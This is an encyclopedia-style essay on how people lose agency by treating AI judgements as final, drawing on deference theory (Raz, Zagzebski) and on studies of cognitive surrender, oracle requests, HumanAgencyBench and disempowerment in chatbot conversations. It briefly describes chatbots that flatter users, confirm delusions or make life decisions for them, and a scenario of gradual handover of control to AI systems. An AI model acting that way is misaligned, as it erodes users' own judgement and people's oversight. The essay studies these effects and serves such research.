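# Loss of human agency when an AI's judgements are treated as final

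## What it means to treat an AI's judgement as final

In moral and political philosophy, loss of human agency concerns what happens to people, and to the worth of their choices, when they follow the judgements of artificial intelligence (AI) systems instead of directing those systems. People have long left judgements to others. They rely on doctors, lawyers and auditors without understanding most of their reasons, as the philosopher Benjamin Lange notes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). AI extends this habit because one system can advise on almost anything at any hour, and because in some fields it now judges better than experts. Lange's examples include systems that read X-rays and other scans faster than doctors and, in some cases, more accurately.

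Two hypothetical cases show how an AI's judgement can be treated as final. In the first, a woman with a job offer abroad describes her circumstances to an AI assistant, asks whether she should take the job, and does what it says. The choice is mainly about her own life, and nobody made her ask. In the second, a town council with too few homes for its applicants lets an AI read each file and decide which families get a home. The families did not choose this arrangement, and some object to it, but all of them have to live with the results.

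The woman's case resembles one that researchers use to test chatbots. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) wrote simulated requests in which a user asks a model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently handed the decision back, so the researchers added to every request an argument for why the model should decide, such as that the user was under stress. People who want someone else to choose can make such arguments too, so the pressure to follow an AI's judgement can come from the user.

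### Agency, autonomy and deference

Agency is the ability to set goals and act effectively on them. Philosophers often use the word in a weaker sense. On the standard conception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The woman has lost no agency in this sense, because she boards the plane on purpose and for a reason, namely that the AI recommended it. If she has lost something, we need a more demanding definition to describe it. Sturgeon and colleagues come closer by defining human agency as the capacity to wilfully shape one's future by taking action in one's environment.

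Someone can become better at acting on her ends while setting fewer of them herself, so the two parts of the definition can change in opposite directions. An AI that finds the woman a flat and fills in her visa forms makes her more effective at moving abroad. If the same AI also decided whether she should move, she set one fewer end for herself, and looking only at her effectiveness would miss that loss.

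Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy typically include two kinds of conditions. Competency conditions cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions cover whether the desires and values that move a person are really her own, which on Harry Frankfurt's influential account requires that she wants to be moved by those desires. Freedom, by contrast, concerns whether anything stops her from acting, wherever her desires come from. Autonomy can also fail in one part of a life. Some addicted smokers govern themselves well except where cigarettes are concerned, and the woman might likewise be autonomous in most things but not in this choice.

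Some writers treat agency as part of autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on general-purpose AI, describes autonomy as involving authenticity and agency, both of which depend on competence. Agency and autonomy are worth distinguishing, because a person can have either without much of the other. A prisoner may hold firmly to her own values but have almost no power to act on them, while a man whose ambitions came from a skilled manipulator may pursue them with great success.

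Deference is believing or doing something because another judge says so, and not because one sees the reasons. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) it means relying on another because one perceives it as more capable than oneself. That is the usual motive, though people also defer because they are tired or because a rule tells them to. (Sturgeon and colleagues use the word in the other direction: in their tests a model "defers" when it leaves the decision to the user.)

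Being persuaded by an AI is different from deferring to it. Suppose an AI tells a woman that the contract for a job abroad includes no health cover, and she checks and declines the job for that reason. She learned a fact from the AI but made the judgement herself. If she declines because the AI advised it, and can give no other reason, she has deferred. Deference comes in degrees. She might rely heavily on the AI's advice but still weigh it against what she wants, or she might let it replace her own reasons, which makes it what philosophers call a pre-emptive reason.

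### Directing an AI and following it

People direct an AI when they set its aims and limits and judge its answers against them, but they follow it when they adopt an aim or accept a verdict it gives them.

The amount of work the AI does doesn't reliably show which of these is happening. Participants in the study *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and where authority over consequential decisions should remain. The woman could have an AI compare rents, taxes, schools and visa rules in a dozen cities and still direct it throughout, by telling it what mattered to her and testing its answers. She could also type one line, get a one-word answer, and follow it.

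The council's position is mixed if councillors write the criteria (overcrowding, illness, time on the waiting list) and the AI applies them, because the council then directs the AI on aims but follows it on individual cases. No set of criteria decides every case. Somebody has to judge whether a steep staircase counts as a health problem, and how many years of waiting outweigh one sick child. If the AI makes these judgements thousands of times, it has made a good part of the town's housing policy. Councillors may sincerely believe that they direct the system when they have only named the things it should consider.

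### Three ways a judgement can be final

An AI's judgement is final when it settles what people believe or do without any person weighing it further. It can become final in people's minds, by rule or in practice.

An AI's judgement is final in a person's mind when they stop deliberating once they have it, as the woman does when she reads the answer. Lange describes a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without understanding which features the system weighed most heavily, and who then stops considering his or her own medical reasoning. Psychologists study a milder, related tendency called automation bias, in which people rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In one randomised experiment covered by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong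 suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. The effect of effort may show only that people avoid work. The effect of attitude is closer to finality in the mind, though annotating material is very different from choosing a country to live in.

A verdict is final by rule when the procedure allows no appeal. The council might rule, for example, that no officer may reopen a housing claim once the AI has decided it. The decision then stands whether or not anyone thinks it is correct, so a family stays without a home even if it is certain that the system misread its file.

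Finality in practice is harder to see, because an override exists on paper but nobody is able or willing to use it. Imagine a housing officer who may reverse any decision, but has three minutes for each file and must write a justification only when she disagrees with the AI. She will reverse very few decisions. Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, warns about institutions that require justification only from those who depart from a recommendation, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). The officer is like a political leader who holds office but has no real power, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* uses as an analogy for a person who has authority over her own motives but no real control of them. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes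 the point for AI assistants that a user who keeps the final choice over whether to use what the assistant produced does not thereby control the action it carries out.

Smith adds that a system preparing the record can determine, before any official exercises judgement, which questions come up at all. If the AI summarises each housing claim and leaves out the staircase, the officer may weigh the summary carefully and still never consider the staircase. The AI's judgement on that point is then final, and a review of outcomes alone cannot detect this.

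Any one of these can hold without the others. The woman is under no rule and can change her mind until she signs the contract, but she treats the verdict as final. The refused family rejects the verdict, but the rule binds them anyway. The officer doubts many of the decisions she passes and no rule forbids her to reverse them, but she is overworked. Remedies that suit one of them do little for another. A right of appeal would help the family, but it would add to the officer's workload and do nothing for the woman, who is already free to change her decision.

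### The easy worry and the hard worry

One worry about treating an AI's judgement as final is that the AI is a bad judge because it makes mistakes, is biased against some applicants, or serves the company that built it. The harm can be severe, but the worry is philosophically simple because almost everyone agrees that people should not treat a bad judge's word as final. They disagree about how bad the judge is and how to improve it.

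Most discussions concern machines that make mistakes. Smith's essay takes up what he calls the "harder case", in which the AI is reliably better than the people who follow it. Each decision to defer to it is often rational, but the capacities people need to stay in control may still weaken.

This report is mainly about the worry that would remain even if the AI made no errors. An objection based on errors gets weaker as the system improves, and it concedes that following the AI would be fine once the errors were gone. It also requires comparing the AI's errors with people's, which its supporters often don't do. Housing officers make mistakes too, and some are prejudiced. If the AI wrongly refuses half as many families as the officers do, a council that keeps the officers has to explain itself to the families it could have housed. Anyone who still thinks the council should keep people in charge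 needs a reason that does not depend on the AI being wrong.

The test by Sturgeon and colleagues reflects both worries. They assume that people should not rely on current models for consequential decisions in one brief exchange, though better models could make this assumption wrong. They also argue that leaving such decisions to a model could reduce "sourcehood", the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of her own actions. Better advice would not obviously fix that and might make it worse, since good advice is easier to follow without thinking.

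For housing claims, "reliably better" has a fairly clear meaning: the AI applies the council's criteria correctly more often than officers do, or predicts more accurately which families will come to harm without a home. For the job abroad, the standard itself is in doubt. The AI may know better than the woman how people like her tend to feel two years after moving, but whether she should care more about that than about being near her father is partly up to her, and she may only find out what she thinks by deciding. The hard worry is strongest if we grant that the AI does better even by standards she would accept on reflection.

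In real cases the two worries mix, because the follower can seldom check which kind of AI she has. One reason, according to Lange, is that a strong record can lead users to treat a system as infallible and assume it has already taken into account whatever they know.

### Task automation and handover

In task automation, an AI does a job whose aims and limits people still set. In a handover, people give AI systems authority over the aims and rules themselves, or let that authority pass to them, so that people no longer govern. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, drew a similar line during a public dispute among AI company leaders in November 2026. His post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, contrasted AI "running the world" with AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish.

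Some people use "handover" more narrowly. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "AI handoverism" to mean the belief that humanity should give control to some all-powerful AI, which would have the ultimate say over the future of the species. Handover in the wider sense requires neither a single machine nor a decision to empower it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI, describes how it could happen in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, so that human involvement only slows the business down. Its managers then have a strong incentive to give up control, and if the same thing happens across the economy, people lose control of commerce through competition alone.

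An AI can have the final say in individual cases without a handover of control. If a council's AI decides every claim without appeal, the council has automated a task, however harshly, as long as councillors can rewrite the criteria, replace the system and be voted out over it. A council is much closer to handover if it keeps a well-staffed appeals desk but lets the AI write the criteria and no longer employs anyone who could write them. A family whose claim is refused may see little difference, since the AI is the only part of the government it has ever dealt with. The family has a point, because the line between doing a job for the council and governing the town is least clear when the job is deciding what other people get.

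This leaves several questions open. How do people gradually go from directing an AI to following it? When is it reasonable to follow a better judge, and what do people lose even then? May a person give up deciding altogether, and may a majority that is content with an AI's verdicts impose them on those who object? How can separate delegations, each sensible when someone made it, add up to an arrangement that nobody can undo?

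## How people come to follow an AI instead of directing it

People usually come to follow an AI gradually. The woman with the job offer abroad might have begun months earlier by asking an AI to correct the spelling in her application. Later she asked it whether the salary was fair and how to answer an awkward email from the recruiter. By the time the offer came, asking whether to take it was just another familiar question. This could happen without her being lazy or the AI pushing her, because the AI answered before she had formed a view, and accepting its answers took less effort than checking them. Having an answer also felt like knowing something, so she asked the next question sooner.

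### The answer comes first

People who have already thought about a question can compare an AI's answer with their own. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw an AI summary and a set of user reviews, then rated what they had read about, including whether they would buy it. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came before the reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. The order could also matter when more is at stake than a purchase. If a woman asks an AI about a decision before she talks to her father, she may hear him as disagreeing with the AI, whereas if she talks to him first, she may treat the AI's answer as one more opinion.

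People who already have a view tend to hold on to it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, participants had an initial belief before they saw the AI's recommendation, and the results were consistent with their giving the advice less weight than their own belief. Earlier research had found the same tendency with human advisers. An AI's influence therefore depends a good deal on whether people have an opinion before they consult it, and it is easy not to form one when a tool answers in seconds.

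### Checking takes more effort than accepting

Accepting an AI's answer takes no effort, while checking it may take as much work as answering the question from scratch. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes people as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, so that explanations protect them from wrong advice only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

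Checking an AI's answer takes much more effort for some questions than for others. If an AI tells a woman considering a job abroad that her contract includes no health cover, she can read the contract. If it tells her that she will be happier abroad, she can only think the whole matter through again or wait two years to find out. A housing officer who suspects that an AI misread a file can read it herself, but the council bought the AI to save her that work. People are therefore most tempted to accept an AI's answer on questions of judgement, where they are also least likely to discover later that it was wrong.

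### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a defined task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps control of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the same contrast to explain why students who finished maths problems faster with AI retained less, although calculators had caused no such decline. Cognitive surrender is close to what the previous section called finality in the mind.

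Shaw and Nave tested for this in three experiments with 1,372 participants, and recorded their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants had a chatbot inside the survey, which they could use or ignore. The researchers secretly instructed it to give the right answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short, confident explanation.

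Participants in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. The table shows the share of questions that Shaw and Nave's participants answered correctly. The two AI columns include people who had the chatbot but did not open it.

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
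|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for those without access, and it was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers from the chatbot. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Their accuracy dropped, and the accuracy of frequent chatbot users depended almost entirely on whether the chatbot was right.

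In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, against 20% for participants who got neither. That is a real improvement, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and frequent users still did far worse when the chatbot was wrong. Immediate feedback is also hard to reproduce elsewhere, since someone who accepts a job, for example, doesn't find out straight away whether she chose correctly.

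People who scored higher on a short test of reasoning ability, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes.

The 80% figure makes the effect look larger than it is. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, and participants without a chatbot got more than half the questions wrong, so some people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer had probably already thought of it. Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender, even if the person checked the answer and made a mistake. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm.

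A larger limit is that the chatbot was rigged to be wrong half the time, and real assistants are not wrong that often on questions like these. Even with the rigged chatbot, participants in the first experiment got about 51% of the questions right overall, slightly better than people managed alone. If they treated an assistant that was right 19 times out of 20 the same way, they would get about 69% right, and their behaviour would look sensible. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational where the system is statistically superior. Their experiments show that people often fail to notice when an AI is wrong, but they cannot show that relying on a good AI is a mistake, or how much people would rely on one. People might surrender more to a good AI, since it gives them fewer reasons to be suspicious. Their surrender would also be harder to detect, because someone who surrendered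 and someone who worked the problem out would usually write down the same correct answer.

### Accepting an answer feels like knowing it

As well as becoming more confident, people become less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that an AI model was likely to get wrong, and the model they used almost always got them wrong.

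In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. But among participants who were offered no money for accuracy, those with AI got 9% of answers right, compared with 28% for those without it. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have reached themselves. When the researchers paid ten cents for a correct answer and deducted ten cents for a wrong one, participants asked the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

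In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to the question, as AI summaries now do in search results, so people could not choose whether to consult it. They declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% without the AI's answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right.

Even so, the woman's uncertainty matters in a way that uncertainty about film trivia doesn't. If she doesn't yet know whether she wants to leave, she has reason to visit the city or ask her father how he would manage. A prompt answer from the AI, even a good one, may end her uncertainty before she does either.

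### The next question comes sooner

Some evidence suggests that, over months and years, people increasingly ask chatbots to supply judgements rather than help them reach their own. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied chat histories donated by 52 people, which held about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. They classed a message as an oracle request if it asked the AI for a judgement, such as "What should my fitness goals be?", but not if it asked for help in reaching one, such as ways to identify fitness goals. The share of oracle requests rose over the period, including requests that the AI make a decision, while requests for a range of options became rarer.

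Requests for a decision were the most common kind in the histories, but participants ranked them fourth when they estimated their own use, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named the kind of request they made most. After they saw the analysis, 35 expressed surprise and 19 said they wanted to use AI less for decisions. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

The participants were 52 paid volunteers who already used chatbots for personal matters, and the trends were weaker in a larger public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The category is also broad. It includes asking an AI to write a text telling a friend that one can't come, where the user has already decided what to say and is still directing the AI. Part of the rise may therefore show people delegating only the writing. The rise in requests for decisions is better evidence that people are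 coming to follow the AI.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for causes. In an experiment with 520 people facing a personal decision, 20% of messages to an AI were oracle requests, against 11% of messages to what participants believed was another person. (The supposed person was an AI model, so its style may explain some of the difference.) In data from a three-week study of 1,015 people, those who talked to a flattering chatbot made slightly more oracle requests than those who talked to a balanced one, and made more of them as the weeks passed. But a chatbot that contradicted its users also received slightly more than the balanced one, so flattery can't be the only cause. An AI that takes a definite side, for or against the user, may lead people to ask for its verdict.

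Many regular users would reject the idea that they are losing agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. The users most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. A father in Singapore said he could now judge the expertise of the clinicians treating his autistic son. A business owner in the United States kept using her chatbot even after it said it would make her an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. She thought it had helped her far more often than it had let her down.

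We should take these reports seriously, since users know things about their lives that no conversation log contains. But daily chatbot users are likely to be people who find chatbots useful, and Beacock and colleagues warn that a feeling of greater agency may not turn into lasting capacity. We also can't tell from the feeling whether users still set their own goals or only reach more of the goals an AI suggests.

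### What people do in ordinary conversations

Experiments can show that people are able to surrender their judgement, but not how often they do so in ordinary life. The largest study of how often this happens is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), two of whose four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. The study used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation might distort the user's picture of reality, as when the AI confirms a delusion; their value judgements, as when they leave it to the AI to say who is right and wrong; or their actions, when they hand over decisions or messages that ought to express their own values.

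The potential for disempowerment is different from actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the position of a doctor, who both controls the treatment and explains the illness. That power could disempower patients, but a patient suffers no loss if the doctor acts as the patient would want.

Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Even the severe rates would mean tens of thousands of cases a day for a large chatbot service.

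The study also grouped similar conversations and summarised them. In one group, users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of these conversations were role-play. In another, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, sent them almost unchanged and came back for more.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm less often. In about one conversation in 5,600, a user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it, with some writing "It wasn't me." In about one in 2,100, a user had adopted a false belief. These rates are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice.

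The count deliberately excludes another group. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference itself as disempowering, so they do not count a man as harmed if he sends a message the AI wrote, gets a warm reply and feels pleased. He may still have lost something if the message was supposed to be his own. Their study mostly measures the easier concern, that the AI gives bad advice or doesn't know what its user values, rather than the harder one this man's case raises.

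The researchers looked for a trend in a separate set of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, which users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations about risky subjects became more frequent, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers could not identify the cause. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in an AI, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

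Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs that users had gone against their own values, and stayed high where users had come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these ratings may show a weakness in training AI on people's immediate reactions, or may reflect a "robust human desire to defer". If the first explanation is right, a company could ask people a month later whether the advice had served them well, and train on their answers. If the second is right, people would still want to be told what to do after thinking it over, and an AI that refused would be overruling them.

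People's desire for direction from an AI seems to be real but to weaken on reflection. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 participants, after they had seen their own histories, how an AI should respond to personal questions. Of these, 24 wanted a balance between direction and support for their own judgement, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

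### Whether an assistant hands the decision back

The assistant's behaviour matters as well as the user's. For HumanAgencyBench, Sturgeon and colleagues sent 25 models 500 simulated requests to make an important life decision. An AI judge scored each response out of ten, deducting points for failing to leave the decision with the user. The average score was 39%. Anthropic's models did best, at 60% on average, and xAI's did worst, at 18%. OpenAI's models differed just as widely from one another, with o3 scoring 49% and GPT-4.1 scoring 3.5%.

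In the typical response, the AI hesitated to decide but ended by recommending a course of action. That may be a reasonable compromise, and a friend might well do the same. But the simulated users had said they would do whatever the AI recommended, and someone who has said that is likely to act on the recommendation and forget the hesitation.

The test covers only a single exchange with an invented user, and its newest models date from 2025. Cheng and colleagues have since studied some newer models by asking them to state what a user with a personal question wanted before answering it. The large commercial models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assumed about half the time that the user wanted a fast answer, while small open models almost never did. The larger and more recent commercial models also made more judgements on the user's behalf than the small ones. On this evidence,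 better models are no more likely to hand decisions back to users.

Developers could fairly easily make models supply fewer ready-made judgements. Cheng and colleagues did so by adding a line to the request saying that the user wanted to figure things out alone, and retraining small models had a similar effect. But the altered responses scored lower on an automatic measure of quality. Two hundred human raters also preferred the original responses at first, and favoured the altered ones only when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Users who want an answer now will probably be annoyed by an assistant that hands decisions back to them, and a competitor can offer one that gives them the answer.

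### Making people judge first

Another approach has people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. The interface might delay the AI's answer or ask users to commit to their own first. Researchers call such measures "cognitive forcing functions", a term that *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* credits to Buçinca and colleagues. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decision tasks, these measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did.

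Results elsewhere are mixed. Three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, especially among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking. If Shaw and Nave are right about who surrenders to AI, these people most need the help. For AI-assisted writing, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several measures and found a significant difference in overreliance between only one pair of them. Users' willingness to make the effort may therefore matter more than which measure a designer chooses.

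People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may still change it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's assessment, so an expert who first estimated 40 and then saw an AI estimate of 60 would end near 50. They relied on the AI more under time pressure. The researchers treat the shift towards the AI as a bias, but it could also be sensible, because the experts had formed their own judgements first, and averaging two judgements of similar quality is usually more accurate than relying on either one.

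A council could ask officers to record their own verdict on each housing claim before they see the AI's. It would then have a record of every disagreement and could review the cases where the officer deferred to the AI. But officers would have to read every file in full, which would take up most of the time the AI saves, so the council might do this for only one file in twenty.

The studies of forcing measures mostly judge success by whether people accept fewer wrong AI answers. If the AI is rarely wrong, a forcing measure prevents few mistakes, and it may cause some when an officer sticks to her own worse verdict. A council that adopted the measure only for accuracy would have good reason to drop it as the AI improved. To keep it, the council would have to value the officer's own judgement for some other reason, such as keeping up her skill or giving the families a person who can answer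 for the decision.

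## When following a better judge is reasonable

A housing officer who has caught the AI in only one mistake all year may wonder why she still judges every file. In much of life, people defer to a better judge. A patient takes the dose on the pharmacist's label, and nobody thinks less of him for not working it out himself. The best-developed defence of this practice comes from a decades-old theory about laws and officials, but it also fits a reliable AI quite well.

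### Raz's account of authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities earn their position by serving the people under them. Suppose the woman with the job offer plans to rent out her flat while she is abroad. She asks an AI where to declare the rent, and it tells her to declare it in both countries. Her case can illustrate the four main parts of the theory, which *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out step by step.

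According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The woman already has reason to obey the tax law and avoid a fine. If the AI told her to declare the rent twice because its maker sold tax software, it would violate the thesis even if the advice happened to be right.

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, one party normally has authority over others when they are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Because the thesis compares ways of deciding rather than single decisions, the woman may do better by following the AI on tax even if she would have answered a few questions better herself. In *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, Rocchè classes Raz's account among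 theories that recommend a less than ideal procedure because it gives the best results in the long run. Whether deference is justified also varies from person to person. In Raz's example, a pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe but should defer to it on other subjects.

The pre-emption thesis, the most disputed part of Raz's account, holds that a directive should replace some of a person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Raz compares an authority to a judge, whose ruling settles a case so that the parties can't argue it again. If the AI has already taken into account that the rent is small and the rules are harsh, the woman would count those facts twice by using them to adjust its answer. She may still think about them, but on Raz's view she should not act on them.

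Finally, the independence condition limits authority to decisions where being correct matters more than deciding for oneself. Tax decisions easily meet this condition, but a decision about whether to emigrate may not, because people partly create what is valuable in their lives by making such choices. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains this in its account of Raz's idea of autonomy.

If all four conditions hold, following an authority is a way of using one's agency. Raz argues that people who follow an authority remain self-reliant because they use their own judgement in recognising it, just as they do in keeping a promise. Kirby points out that this works only if the follower reliably believes that the authority meets the conditions. A woman who moved from accepting an AI's spelling corrections to following its career advice, without asking whether it was good at career advice,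 may never have judged whether it met the conditions.

An authority can also help by coordinating people. Drivers do better if someone picks a side of the road, whichever side it is, and a council's waiting list works only if every family is on the same list. But *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) argues that coordination can't justify authority by itself, since a tyrant can coordinate people too. The case for following an AI therefore rests mainly on its being the better judge.

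### The same argument for belief

Raz's theory is mainly about action. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief, and *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes her two main claims. The first is that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces my other reasons. The second is that I am justified in treating another person's belief this way if I conscientiously judge that adopting it is more likely to give me a belief that survives my own reflection than working the matter out myself.

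Both versions rest on what Lange calls the track-record argument. If a judge reliably outperforms you in some field, your best route to the truth is to adopt its verdicts. Any compromise, such as averaging its view with yours, lets some of your extra errors back in. He uses "AI preemptionism" for the view that people should treat a proven AI's outputs this way, and he sees why it attracts people. In narrow fields, some systems don't get tired, lack some human biases, and can improve much faster than a human expert.

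McMyler agrees that authority over belief exists, but doubts that Zagzebski has described it correctly. People looking for a lecture may follow a crowd they know is going to it. They trust the crowd's beliefs about where the room is more than their own, but nobody in the crowd has told them anything, so McMyler sees no authority there. A system that gives each housing file a risk score seems closer to the crowd than to a commanding officer, because its score can be excellent evidence without being an instruction.

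He also doubts that reasons for belief can be pre-emptive at all. A dieter can set aside his wish for cake, but a patient can't make a rash stop being evidence of an allergy by deciding to ignore it. This objection may be less serious than it sounds, because the patient can know that the rash is evidence and still act on the better judge's diagnosis.

### What overriding a better judge is worth

To illustrate the track-record argument, suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and an AI does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. Out of 1,000 questions, only the AI is right on 270 and only the person is right on 70. The AI is therefore right on 79% of the 340 questions on which they disagree.

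The person scores 90% if she always follows the AI and 80% if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree. Raz considered a subtler compromise, in which a follower treats the authority's reasons as, say, 20% stronger than they seem to her. He rejected it because she would keep making mistakes at her old, higher rate whenever she still disagreed after the adjustment.

But Quigley objects that Raz assumes the follower has no other relevant information, when she often does. Suppose there are 50 questions where she disagrees with the AI and can tell that she knows something it missed, and she is right on 40 of them. If she overrides the AI on those 50 and follows it on everything else, she gains 40 right answers and loses 10, which raises her score to 93%. So a person with some insight into her own strengths can outperform a better judge by following it selectively.

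Overriding the AI helps only if she is right more than half the time when she does it. On average she is right in only 21% of disagreements, so a vague feeling that the AI has made a mistake isn't enough reason to override it.

If the AI is instead right 99% of the time, only the AI is right on 297 of the 1,000 questions, and only the person is right on 7. Overriding it on exactly those 7 would raise her accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points compared with always following it. In the earlier case, she spotted 40 of the 70 questions on which only she was right and wrongly overrode the AI on 10 of the 270 on which only it was right. At the same rates, she would now spot 4 of the 7 and wrongly override the AI on 11 of the 297, so she would do worse than by always following it.

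| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 70% |
| Always following the AI | 90% | 99% |
| Overriding with the same alertness | 93% | 98.3% |
| Overriding perfectly | 97% | 99.7% |

The example is artificial. People and AI systems often get the same hard questions wrong, which leaves people fewer chances to correct the AI. A person may know things the AI doesn't, but even if she knew the answer to every question the 99% accurate system got wrong, she could raise its accuracy by only one percentage point.

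A percentage point can also matter a great deal. For a council deciding 10,000 housing claims, 0.7% is 70 families. To find those families, though, an officer would have to judge all 10,000 files herself, and she would disagree with the AI on about 3,040 of them. Her time would be better spent on the cases where a mistake would be worst. The example counts all mistakes equally, but a council might accept a few extra small errors to prevent one that leaves a sick child on the street.

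The argument that people should keep judging for themselves because they will get better results is strong while the AI is mediocre, but it weakens as the AI improves.

### A habit that can be broken

The selective follower in the example does what Quigley recommends. Quigley thinks Raz was right about the drawbacks of constant deliberation but wrong to conclude that people should exclude their own reasons. Suppose that during a pandemic a government divides the country into districts and bans travel between them. A man lives just inside one district, and a relative who is ill and can't get proper care lives a few streets away in the next. The man is no expert on epidemics, and the government had to draw the line somewhere. It still seems clear that he should cross it and help.

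Raz exempts people from authority in fields where they are experts, but the man's advantage, which Quigley calls "accidental expertise", doesn't belong to any field. Nobody can list in advance the cases in which a follower will happen to know something important, so the follower has to think about each case to find out whether the authority binds her there, even though pre-emption was supposed to make that thinking unnecessary.

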